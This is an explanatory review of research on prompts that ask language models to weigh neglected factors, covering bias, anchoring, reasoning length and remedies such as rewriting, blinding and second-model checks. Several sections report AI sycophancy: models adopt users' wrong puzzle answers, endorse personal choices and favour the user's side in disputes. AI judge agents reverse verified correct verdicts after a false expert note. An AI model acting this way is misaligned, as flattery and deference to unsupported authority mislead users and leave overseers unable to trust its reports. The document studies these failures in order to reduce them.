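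*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* tested a prompt that had a model first decide whether the situation called for treating groups differently, then answer the question based on that decision. Across ten models and four sets of value questions, this method recognised the largest number of relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations, ahead of self-debiasing prompts and definitions of fairness. The researchers take this as evidence that models can recognise such differences but tend to fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone alike.

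The decisions in the first step suggest another explanation. Exactly half of the questions in each set call for different treatment, but the models often chose it at rates far from half. The table shows how often four of the models chose different treatment.

| Model | Stereotyped assumptions | Offensive statements | Affirmative action | Cultural appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 98.9% |
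| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 64.2% | 99.8% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.1% | 98.9% | 37.7% | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.0% | 32.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% |

Llama 3 8B decided that groups should be treated differently in almost every question, so at most 51% of its decisions in any set could have been right. GPT-5.6 Luna did the same on affirmative action, where at most 53% could have been right, but it decided against different treatment in most questions on cultural appropriation. A model that always favours different treatment will recognise more of the relevant differences without judging whether they are relevant. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it named the two options "Liberty" and "Difference", after principles from John Rawls's theory of justice that fit some of the questions poorly.

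The researchers also replaced the models' decisions with the correct ones, and then with their opposites. On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, correct decisions led to better final answers, as expected. On the other two sets, the models did about as well with wrong decisions as with correct ones.

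## Whether longer reasoning makes models more selective

Asking a model to decide whether a factor matters before it answers adds one step of reasoning about relevance. Many current models already reason for much longer by default, writing hundreds or thousands of tokens (word fragments) before they answer. Longer reasoning may help a model recognize and discard an irrelevant detail, or it may lead the model to invent a use for the detail, as accountable students did when they worked out what Robert's cheerfulness implied about his grades.

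### More thinking about the same biases

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether reasoning reduces six biases, using five short management scenarios for each. Every scenario has two versions that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the choice, such as an arbitrary number or whether the wording stresses gains or losses. The bias score is how far this difference moves a model's average choice along the answer scale. It runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no effect and a positive score means the choice moved in the direction people's choices usually do.

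In four model families, Kraishan compared a reasoning model with either a similar non-reasoning model or the same model with reasoning turned off. The irrelevant difference shifted the reasoning models' choices slightly more, by 0.031 on average, measuring the size of the shift and not its direction. This increase may be due to chance (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074), but a sizeable benefit from reasoning is unlikely. Bias also did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned more.

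That second result is weaker than it sounds, because the models didn't reason very much. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 to 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model used between 1,000 and 1,700 at every limit, including zero. The experiment provides little evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

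Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. Findings from other studies are mixed on whether reasoning reduces it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that explicit reasoning usually reduced anchoring in two small models, though none of the remedies it tried cut the effect by more than about 10%. Jhang cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, and a third in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor.

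### Restating the irrelevant number

For the anchoring scenarios, Kraishan also tested an added instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by 0.004 to 0.036. The average fall was 0.015, about 9% of the original effect. Anchoring fell for five of the seven models, and with only five scenarios the result just misses statistical significance (p = .057).

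Repeating the anchor did not increase anchoring in any of the five scenarios. This contradicts a simple explanation for instructions that backfire, which is that mentioning a piece of evidence always gives it more weight. A 95% interval for the change in anchoring, calculated from the five scenarios, runs from about −0.031 to +0.001. The instruction may have had no effect, but any increase is probably very small.

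Mentioning a concept does affect a model internally. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling models not to mention a concept can make them more likely to produce it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a concept was easiest to detect in a model's internal state when the prompt simply mentioned it, harder when the prompt said to suppress it, and much harder when the concept was absent. But a model can represent a concept without using it as a reason for an answer.

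The restating instruction mentioned the anchor without suggesting that it was relevant. An instruction like "consider the base rate" mentions the base rate and also suggests that it is relevant, so any extra weight may come from the suggestion rather than the mention. Kraishan's experiment can't confirm this, because the instruction also repeated any useful numbers in the prompt and the experiment didn't include a comparison with restating something else.

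### When reasoning finds a use for a distractor

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports cases that closely fit the second prediction. In one task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, much as Tetlock and Boettger's students did for Robert. Study hours had the strongest correlation with real grades (0.73), and without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on them. As it reasoned longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress, which were less informative, and its errors grew.

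In another task, the model had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with long reasoning. Gema and colleagues read the written reasoning and found that models tried to use all the information in the prompt. The models sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant statements.

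These failures depended on the model and the task. Qwen3-32B predicted grades better with more reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 showed no clear trend. Showing models 8 or 16 example students with their actual grades largely corrected their reliance on sleep and stress. Long reasoning also didn't notably hurt performance on Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, which contain an added irrelevant sentence. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

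Lee and colleagues likewise report that when the prompt contained distractors, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. They also found that giving reasoning models tools such as a search engine and a calculator improved results on clean prompts but worsened them on prompts with distractors.

Comparing longer and shorter answers can mislead, though, because a model may reason longer when it is already struggling. *Value Leakage* (2026) shows that the same problem can make reasoning look helpful. It used estimation questions in which one side of a threshold suited the model's values better. On eight of the nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7's answers were less biased when it reasoned longer. But models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side that suited their values less, so the pattern doesn't show that reasoning reduced the bias. Gema and colleagues' strongest evidence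 therefore comes from experiments in which they set the amount of reasoning themselves.

### Room to correct a mistake

*Room to Reconsider* shows the clearest gain from longer reasoning. It gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply before giving a final answer, with a limit of either 1,024 tokens or a shorter one of 96 tokens for the Qwen models and 256 for OLMo.

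The table shows the change from short to long replies. The d′ values are calculated from the rates, with a corrected mistake counted as a hit and an abandoned right answer as a false alarm.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exam | 12.3% → 43.2% | 8.4% → 13.6% | 0.22 → 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, general exam | 21.8% → 43.1% | 13.0% → 12.6% | 0.35 → 0.97 |
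| Qwen3-4B, science exam | 21.3% → 49.6% | 3.6% → 3.6% | 1.00 → 1.79 |
| OLMo-2-7B, general exam | 27.3% → 33.7% | 16.9% → 19.7% | 0.35 → 0.43 |

In the three Qwen rows, corrections rose much more than abandoned answers. The challenge raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points with long replies, but left it unchanged or slightly lower with short ones.

The link between yielding and updating also weakened in the models' internal states when replies were longer. The researcher trained a simple classifier on those states to predict which wrong answers the models would correct, then used it to predict which right answers they would abandon. The classifier improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone when replies were short, but not when they were long. This would be expected if a general readiness to change answers mattered less once the model could work through the question.

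The short limit usually cut the Qwen models off before they had finished, so the comparison is between unfinished and finished reasoning. It doesn't show that even longer reasoning would help further. The challenge also contained no evidence, so the models were judging their own answers rather than a fact in the prompt. A system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference, but the test used only short replies.

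Even with a higher d′, a challenge can lower accuracy if the model has few mistakes to correct. The challenge helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B on the general exam, this limit is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76%, and its initial accuracy was below that, at 66%. OLMo-2-7B started at 76.6% on the science exam, just above its limit of 74.2%, and lost 1.2 points, though a loss that small could be due to chance.

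### Gift cards and treats

The choice between ordinary and expensive jam has no correct answer. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 products. Before each choice, they added a detail that encourages people to think about either enjoyment or practicality. For example, the shopper was paying with a gift card or from a bank account, and could keep the unspent balance either way.

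On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often after a detail about enjoyment as after one about practicality. Larger models weren't consistently less affected. The two larger Qwen3 models shifted less than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B shifted about three times as much as the 4B version. When Sun and colleagues turned on reasoning in the four Qwen3 models, the effect didn't shrink in any of them, and it grew significantly in two.

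Some of these details were arguably relevant. A shopper who wants a treat would probably prefer the better jam, so a model that reasons about the shopper's wishes may have good reason to choose it. The gift card is closer to being irrelevant, and it had the smallest effect, raising premium choices by 36% compared with 248% for the treat.

### Judges that checked the work and then deferred

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI agents that judge whether another agent has completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each gave a verdict, then judged the same work again with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict. The note was false whenever the judge's first verdict was correct, yet judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after seeing it.

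One agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. When the judge was given the note, it confirmed that all 200 were there, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and gave the work a failing grade. Brown and colleagues had a panel of models classify the harmful reversals. The panel classified 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's reversals and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as cases where the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then overrode it.

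These two judges were also more likely to reverse a correct verdict when they had investigated for longer (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). For two open-weight judges, the correlations were negative (−0.27 and −0.12). The extra checking may not have caused the reversals, since a judge may investigate longer when its findings contradict an expert.

An expert's verdict is normally relevant evidence, so the judges' mistake was to give it more weight than what they had seen themselves. A one-line instruction to distrust earlier reviews and rely on the evidence cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of Sonnet's mistakes that were corrected after an accurate note, from 30% to 12%. The d′ for these rates rises only from 0.39 to 0.47, so the instruction mostly made Sonnet less responsive to all notes, whether right or wrong.

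### Why the results differ

Whether longer reasoning makes a model more selective depends partly on whether the reasoning can produce a result to check the misleading item against. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a user repeatedly push a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, or ask the model to endorse a personal choice. They tested two models, with reasoning off and at its maximum.

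| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Solved hard puzzles before any pushback | 69.9% → 100% | 24.4% → 98.1% |
| Adopted the user's wrong answer to them | 19.2% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% |
| Endorsed the user's personal choice | 44.2% → 25.2% | 91.0% → 89.6% |

With reasoning off, the eight models in the study gave in on 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those about hard puzzles they could. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly by helping them find the answer. It had no such consistent effect on personal choices, which have no answer to find, and the same is true of Sun and colleagues' products. The puzzle figures leave out some of Claude's conversations because its reasoning on the largest problems exceeded 64,000 tokens. The user was never right about a puzzle, so this part of the study doesn't test whether the models would accept a good correction.

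Longer reasoning doesn't always help a model ignore a misleading item, even when the answer can be checked, as the apple and the orange show. It also matters whether the item is a claim about the answer or only a cue. If a user says that the Dane owns the dog, the model's own working can contradict that claim. An anchor or a gift card contains no claim about the answer, so a model can reason correctly at length without reaching a step that rules it out.

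Claims pose a different danger because the model may defer to the source even after refuting the claim. In a test with Sonnet, Brown and colleagues found that a note asserting a fault had far more effect than one asking the judge to check for it. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as unrelated text of the same length. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy, but that models remain more prone to it when the pressure comes from an authority. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models fail under repeated pushback, they most often keep their written reasoning correct but change the final answer to a wrong one.

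Reasoning may also make a model more thorough in following a request to use a particular factor. One of Sun and colleagues' details was close to an instruction, telling the model to focus either on how the product would improve the user's experience or on practical trade-offs. When told to focus on the user's experience, all four Qwen3 models gave more weight to quality and less to price with reasoning turned on, but not all of them did with it off. This is good if quality matters, but if a prompt asks for a factor that is irrelevant to the case, the same thoroughness could increase the error unless the model also uses its reasoning to question whether the factor applies. Running the crossed design at low and high reasoning effort would show which happens, but none of these studies did that with an instruction to consider neglected evidence.

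## When such instructions help, and how to word them

People write these instructions because models overlook important facts, especially when a request points them at something else. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each description included a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a lung. The models almost always mentioned the dangerous finding when asked for all significant findings, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

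A model that describes only the nodule is arguably following its instructions, but most people would want a radiologist to mention other findings too. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned them in at least 83% of a smaller set of cases. GPT-5 never did, although only nine of its answers to the work-up request were usable.

Asking a model to describe everything can also make it report things that aren't there. Shin also pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images. GPT-4o never mentioned the object while counting ribs. When told to describe everything, including anything unexpected, it reported most of the objects, but it reported an object in 36% of the 11 images that had none. With so few images, the exact rate is uncertain.

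### Tests in which the neglected factor always matters

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang et al., 2026) tested for neglect with 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Each question is about one thing, but the best answer also depends on a detail elsewhere in the story. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 21 models, answered 67.9% of the questions correctly. It got every question right for 42.8% of the stories.

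Consistency is a strict measure because each story has about three questions, and a model fails the story if it gets any of them wrong. Cai and colleagues estimate, from which wrong options the models chose, that the models ignored the hidden detail outright in 9–20% of cases.

Cai and colleagues then tried a prompt for recovering overlooked relations. The model writes questions about what might have led to each sentence of the story and what might follow from it, discards the less useful questions, and answers with the rest in its context. Accuracy rose in all ten models tested, by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. Without the discarding step, the average gain fell only from 3.0 points to 2.5.

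Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied whether models warn that a correlation may not show a cause. In one of six scenarios, a firm's staff spent 40% less time writing reports after the firm adopted AI, but other changes to its workflow could explain the drop. Four models named a specific problem of this kind in 91.7–100% of their answers when asked to examine the data academically, but in 6.7–18.3% when asked for practical advice.

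After the models gave practical advice, Okumura prompted them with one line: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Depending on the model, 71.4–100% of the answers that had lacked a warning then included one.

The academic prompt also included a request for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", which is much the same instruction. The drop in caution may therefore be due as much to the missing phrase as to the practical setting. The user's question also mattered. In the one practical scenario where the user asked how to judge the evidence, the models gave a warning in 34 of 40 answers. Only 1 of 200 answers included a warning in the other five scenarios, where the user mostly asked how to carry out or present a plan.

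Neither study included controls. In *MixRea*, the best answer always takes the hidden detail into account, so a model is never marked down for treating every detail as significant. In Okumura's scenarios, the data never justify a causal claim, so a model that would raise the same doubts about a well-run randomised trial could still score 100%. Both studies show that models neglect relevant considerations and that a prompt can reduce this neglect, but the gains could come entirely from models applying such considerations more widely, whether or not they are relevant.

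Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, show what can happen to such gains when a test includes controls. They start with a question that spread on social media: should you walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. But a model that answers "drive" may just be biased towards driving. To check for this, Li and colleagues also ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, where the car isn't needed.

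They built 100 such pairs, each with a practical constraint that applies in one version but not the other. All ten models they tested acted on constraints that didn't apply more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint, but it acted as if one applied in 18% of the cases where none did. The people who checked the questions made the same mistake in about 10% of those cases.

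One prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on an earlier set of questions lowered the model's selectivity (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) by 0.04 on the matched pairs. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity.

### When wider use pays

An instruction that only widens use can still be worth adding if the factor matters often enough. For the invented model, wider use fixed 25 of every 100 cases where the factor matters and spoiled 20 of every 100 where it doesn't. If *p* is the share of cases where the factor matters, the two effects balance when

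25*p* = 20(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 20/45, or about 44%. If both errors are equally bad, the instruction pays only when the factor matters in more than 44% of cases.

A miss and a needless use are rarely equally bad. If a miss is *r* times as bad, the break-even share becomes 20/(20 + 25*r*).

| Cost of a miss compared with a needless use | The factor must matter in more than |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 80% of cases |
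| Half | 62% |
| Equal | 44% |
| Twice | 29% |
| Five times | 14% |
| Ten times | 7% |

When a factor is rarely relevant, telling the model to consider it is worthwhile only if missing it is much worse than mentioning it needlessly. Suppose drug interactions matter in 5% of the questions people ask a medical assistant. Over 1,000 questions, the instruction would help the assistant catch about 12 more interactions, but it would also lead to 190 more needless mentions. Missing an interaction would therefore have to be more than 15 times as bad as mentioning one needlessly. That seems plausible for a dangerous interaction, but not for a minor one.

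The same formula limits how much harm Okumura's request could do. The request raised the rate at which GPT 5.5 warned about unjustified causal claims from 13% to 100%. At worst, it also took the model from never doubting a justified claim to always doubting it. Even then, if a missed warning and a false alarm are equally bad, the request would do more good than harm when more than 54% of the claims were unjustified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose warning rate rose less, the threshold is 60%. A manager who mostly sees before-and-after comparisons could reasonably add the request even without knowing its false-alarm rate.

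For other instructions, the surest way to lower the break-even share is to prevent false alarms. If the invented instruction raised false alarms by 5 points instead of 20, the share would fall from 44% to 17%, assuming a false alarm is as bad as a miss.

### Saying when the factor applies

The simplest change is to say when the factor is relevant. An instruction about base rates might read: "If you know how common the condition is among patients like this one, use that figure. If the only figure is for a different group, leave it out."

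The evidence for such wording is mixed. Yoon and colleagues' prompt, which covered both when to use a stored preference and when to withhold it, greatly improved some models' discrimination between the two cases. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, clearer safety wording mostly moved the threshold. The base-rate wording above is untested.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested such a rule on both kinds of case. Game software often gives a language model more information than its character should have, such as a conversation in a language the character doesn't speak. The model should use what the character knows and withhold the rest. Zhang measured how often replies revealed a hidden fact and subtracted the rate expected from guessing.

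In 11 open-weight models, leaks measured 82 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 87 for speech it couldn't hear. Zhang then added a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. This made the models somewhat more selective, since the leaks fell by 20 and 19 points, but also somewhat more reluctant to use facts in general, since they became 9 points less likely to use facts the character did know.

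Most of these models could correctly report what the character had heard when asked separately, yet they still used facts the character had not heard. Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely leaked hidden facts without the rule and used permitted ones about 99% of the time. A strong model may therefore gain little from the rule.

### Rating relevance before answering

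The model can also judge relevance as a separate step. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on systems that search for documents and then answer from them. A model rated each document's relevance from 0 to 5, and only the highest-rated documents went into the prompt for the answer.

This improved the average accuracy of five open-weight models on all three sets of questions. With room for five documents, Llama 3.1 70B went from 69.6% to 76.4% on questions whose search results conflict. But Mistral 7B got slightly worse on the same questions (65.8% to 63.7%). Rating each document three times and averaging changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so one rating is enough.

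The ratings helped mainly by keeping documents out. They raised Llama's accuracy by 11.4 points when only three documents fit, but by only 2.1 points when nearly all of them fit and the ratings could change only their order. Lee and colleagues did not show the ratings to the model that wrote the answer.

Their result therefore doesn't show that a prompt like "first rate how relevant each fact is, then answer" would work, because the irrelevant facts would still be there. The nearest evidence is discouraging. When *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* prompted models to first label whether a difference between groups mattered, Llama 3 8B labeled it as mattering in almost every question.

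### Taking the irrelevant text out

If the presence of irrelevant text harms a model's answer, the model could rewrite the prompt without it. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had Llama 2 70B first extract the useful and unbiased parts of a prompt, then answer from the extract alone. They tested this method on 200 trivia questions in which the user also offered a tentative opinion about the answer.

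| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to be unbiased | 71.7% |
| Rewritten question, with the original kept | 74.5% |
| Rewritten question alone | 80.3% |
| Question that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

Rewriting recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but the gain was about a third smaller when the original text stayed in the prompt. On Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the irrelevant sentence was on topic, while an instruction to ignore irrelevant information didn't help consistently. Blocking certain attention heads, as Kukreja and colleagues did, works on a similar principle but requires access to the model's internals.

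Rewriting also removes useful information. Some of the users' opinions were correct, and the model did better with those than with no opinion at all, so the rewritten prompts lost that advantage. The benefits of rewriting outweighed this loss in this test because two of the three kinds of comment pointed away from the right answer, but the tradeoff would be less favorable if users were usually right.

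Zhang measured this loss in six newer open-weight models, which filtered a scene for what a character could know and then answered from the result. Filtering made them 28.6 points less likely to use speech the character understood and 41.2 points less likely to use messages the character was allowed to read. Qwen3.8-27B replaced a line of Japanese with "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese.

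A gentler version of the instruction had the model list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This reduced leaks by about 65% and lowered the use of permitted facts by only 2 points. It failed when the list was wrong, which happened often with GLM-4.7-Flash. When the character couldn't understand the speech, 91% of that model's lists included the hidden facts anyway.

The best filter was ordinary software that used the game's own records to decide what went into the prompt. Leaks fell to zero, and the use of permitted facts hardly changed. A game can record who heard what, but few databases record which facts bear on a patient's diagnosis. Developers can copy this method only where a reliable rule already separates relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

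### Asking a copy that has not seen the detail

Some details, such as a loan applicant's race, should never affect a decision. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared ways of getting a model to disregard such details. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, with and without the person's race and gender. The baseline is the model's answer when it doesn't know these details, and the table shows the average distance from that baseline in log-odds. A distance of 1 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of 2.7.

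| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, which the models gave without seeing race or gender. Some instructions made models readier to say yes to everyone, which also increases the distance, so this doesn't mean that race and gender gained weight. Average differences between groups mostly shrank.

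Christian and Mazor then sent the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model and gave the copy's answer to the original. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than when they received no instruction, and significant differences between groups disappeared.

They also tested 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. Each prompt gave both sides' accounts in full, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by 9.34 log-odds on average. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94. Giving GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy that saw neutral labels reduced the bias much more reliably. It still overrode that verdict in about a fifth of cases, slightly more often when the verdict went against the user.

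The models seldom consulted a copy on their own. GPT-4.1 had a tool for doing so, but used it only 24% of the time when told to ignore race and gender, and never when told not to discriminate. Developers who want this protection should therefore build the redaction into their software. Christian and Mazor's main results also depend on redactions they prepared themselves, and they tested only two models, neither recent.

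Blinding is appropriate for details that are irrelevant in every case. It would do harm in the question about the hijab and the baseball cap, because the answer depends on the person's religion. None of Christian and Mazor's cases was like this, so they don't show how much harm blinding does when the hidden detail matters.

### A second model that looks for omissions

A developer can have one model do the task and another check for neglected factors, instead of asking one model to do both. Shin had GPT-4o mini write reports on 24 scans with a dangerous second finding, and it omitted the finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each report against the original description for critical omissions and caught all 24.

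Shin also ran the check on 24 scans with no second finding, so this is one of the few remedies with a measured false-alarm rate. The checker raised three false alerts (12.5%), none of which reported a nonexistent acute condition. Even if a false alert were as bad as a missed finding, a check with these rates would do more good than harm if more than 11% of scans had a dangerous second finding. If a missed finding were 100 times as bad as a false alert, one scan in 800 would be enough.

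These rates come from an easy test. The dangerous findings were stated plainly in writing, and the harmless scans had none. A harder test would include old scars and other findings that sound alarming but don't matter. Okumura similarly recommends that, for business advice, one model propose a plan and another check its causal claims, but did not test this.

### A test for prompt writers

Someone who writes prompts can run the crossed design without any access to the model's internals.

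1. **Write pairs of cases.** Change one fact, so that the factor should affect the answer in one version and not in the other. In one of Li and colleagues' pairs, the only difference is that a couch becomes a lamp.
2. **Have people label them before running the model.** Li and colleagues required at least four of five raters to agree on each answer, and 41 of their 141 candidate scenarios failed the checks. If people can't agree whether the factor matters, the case can't show whether the model judged it correctly.
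3. **Run every case with and without the instruction, several times each.** A third version with a neutral sentence of the same length shows whether extra text alone changes the answers.
4. **Report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for each prompt.** If a rate is 0% or 100%, d′ is infinite, so the usual fix is to add half a case to the count and one to the total.
5. **Compare the change with the break-even share.** A sample of real requests shows how often the factor matters in practice, which may be far less often than in the test.

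The number of cases limits what the test can detect. With 20 irrelevant cases, a false-alarm rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 points, as large as the increase in the invented example. With 100 cases, the margin is about 9 points. The writer should set some pairs aside while adjusting the wording, because an instruction tuned to particular cases may fail on new ones.

A model used to grade answers can make the same mistake as the models it is grading. Li and colleagues found that a judge model told about the constraint marked nearly every correct answer as wrong in the cases where the constraint was absent. Asking for a choice between two fixed options avoids this problem, since a simple program can score the answers.

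The test should use the product's complete prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that set out reasoning steps got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when used alone. Inside two longer production prompts, the same text succeeded in 0% and 30% of 20 trials. That result covers only one question, but Zhang found comparable effects across 96 scenes. Changing only the layout of the scene information raised Gemma-4-31B's leaks of unheard speech from 0 to 62 points. A prompt writer should therefore repeat the test after changing the model, the surrounding prompt or the format of the data.
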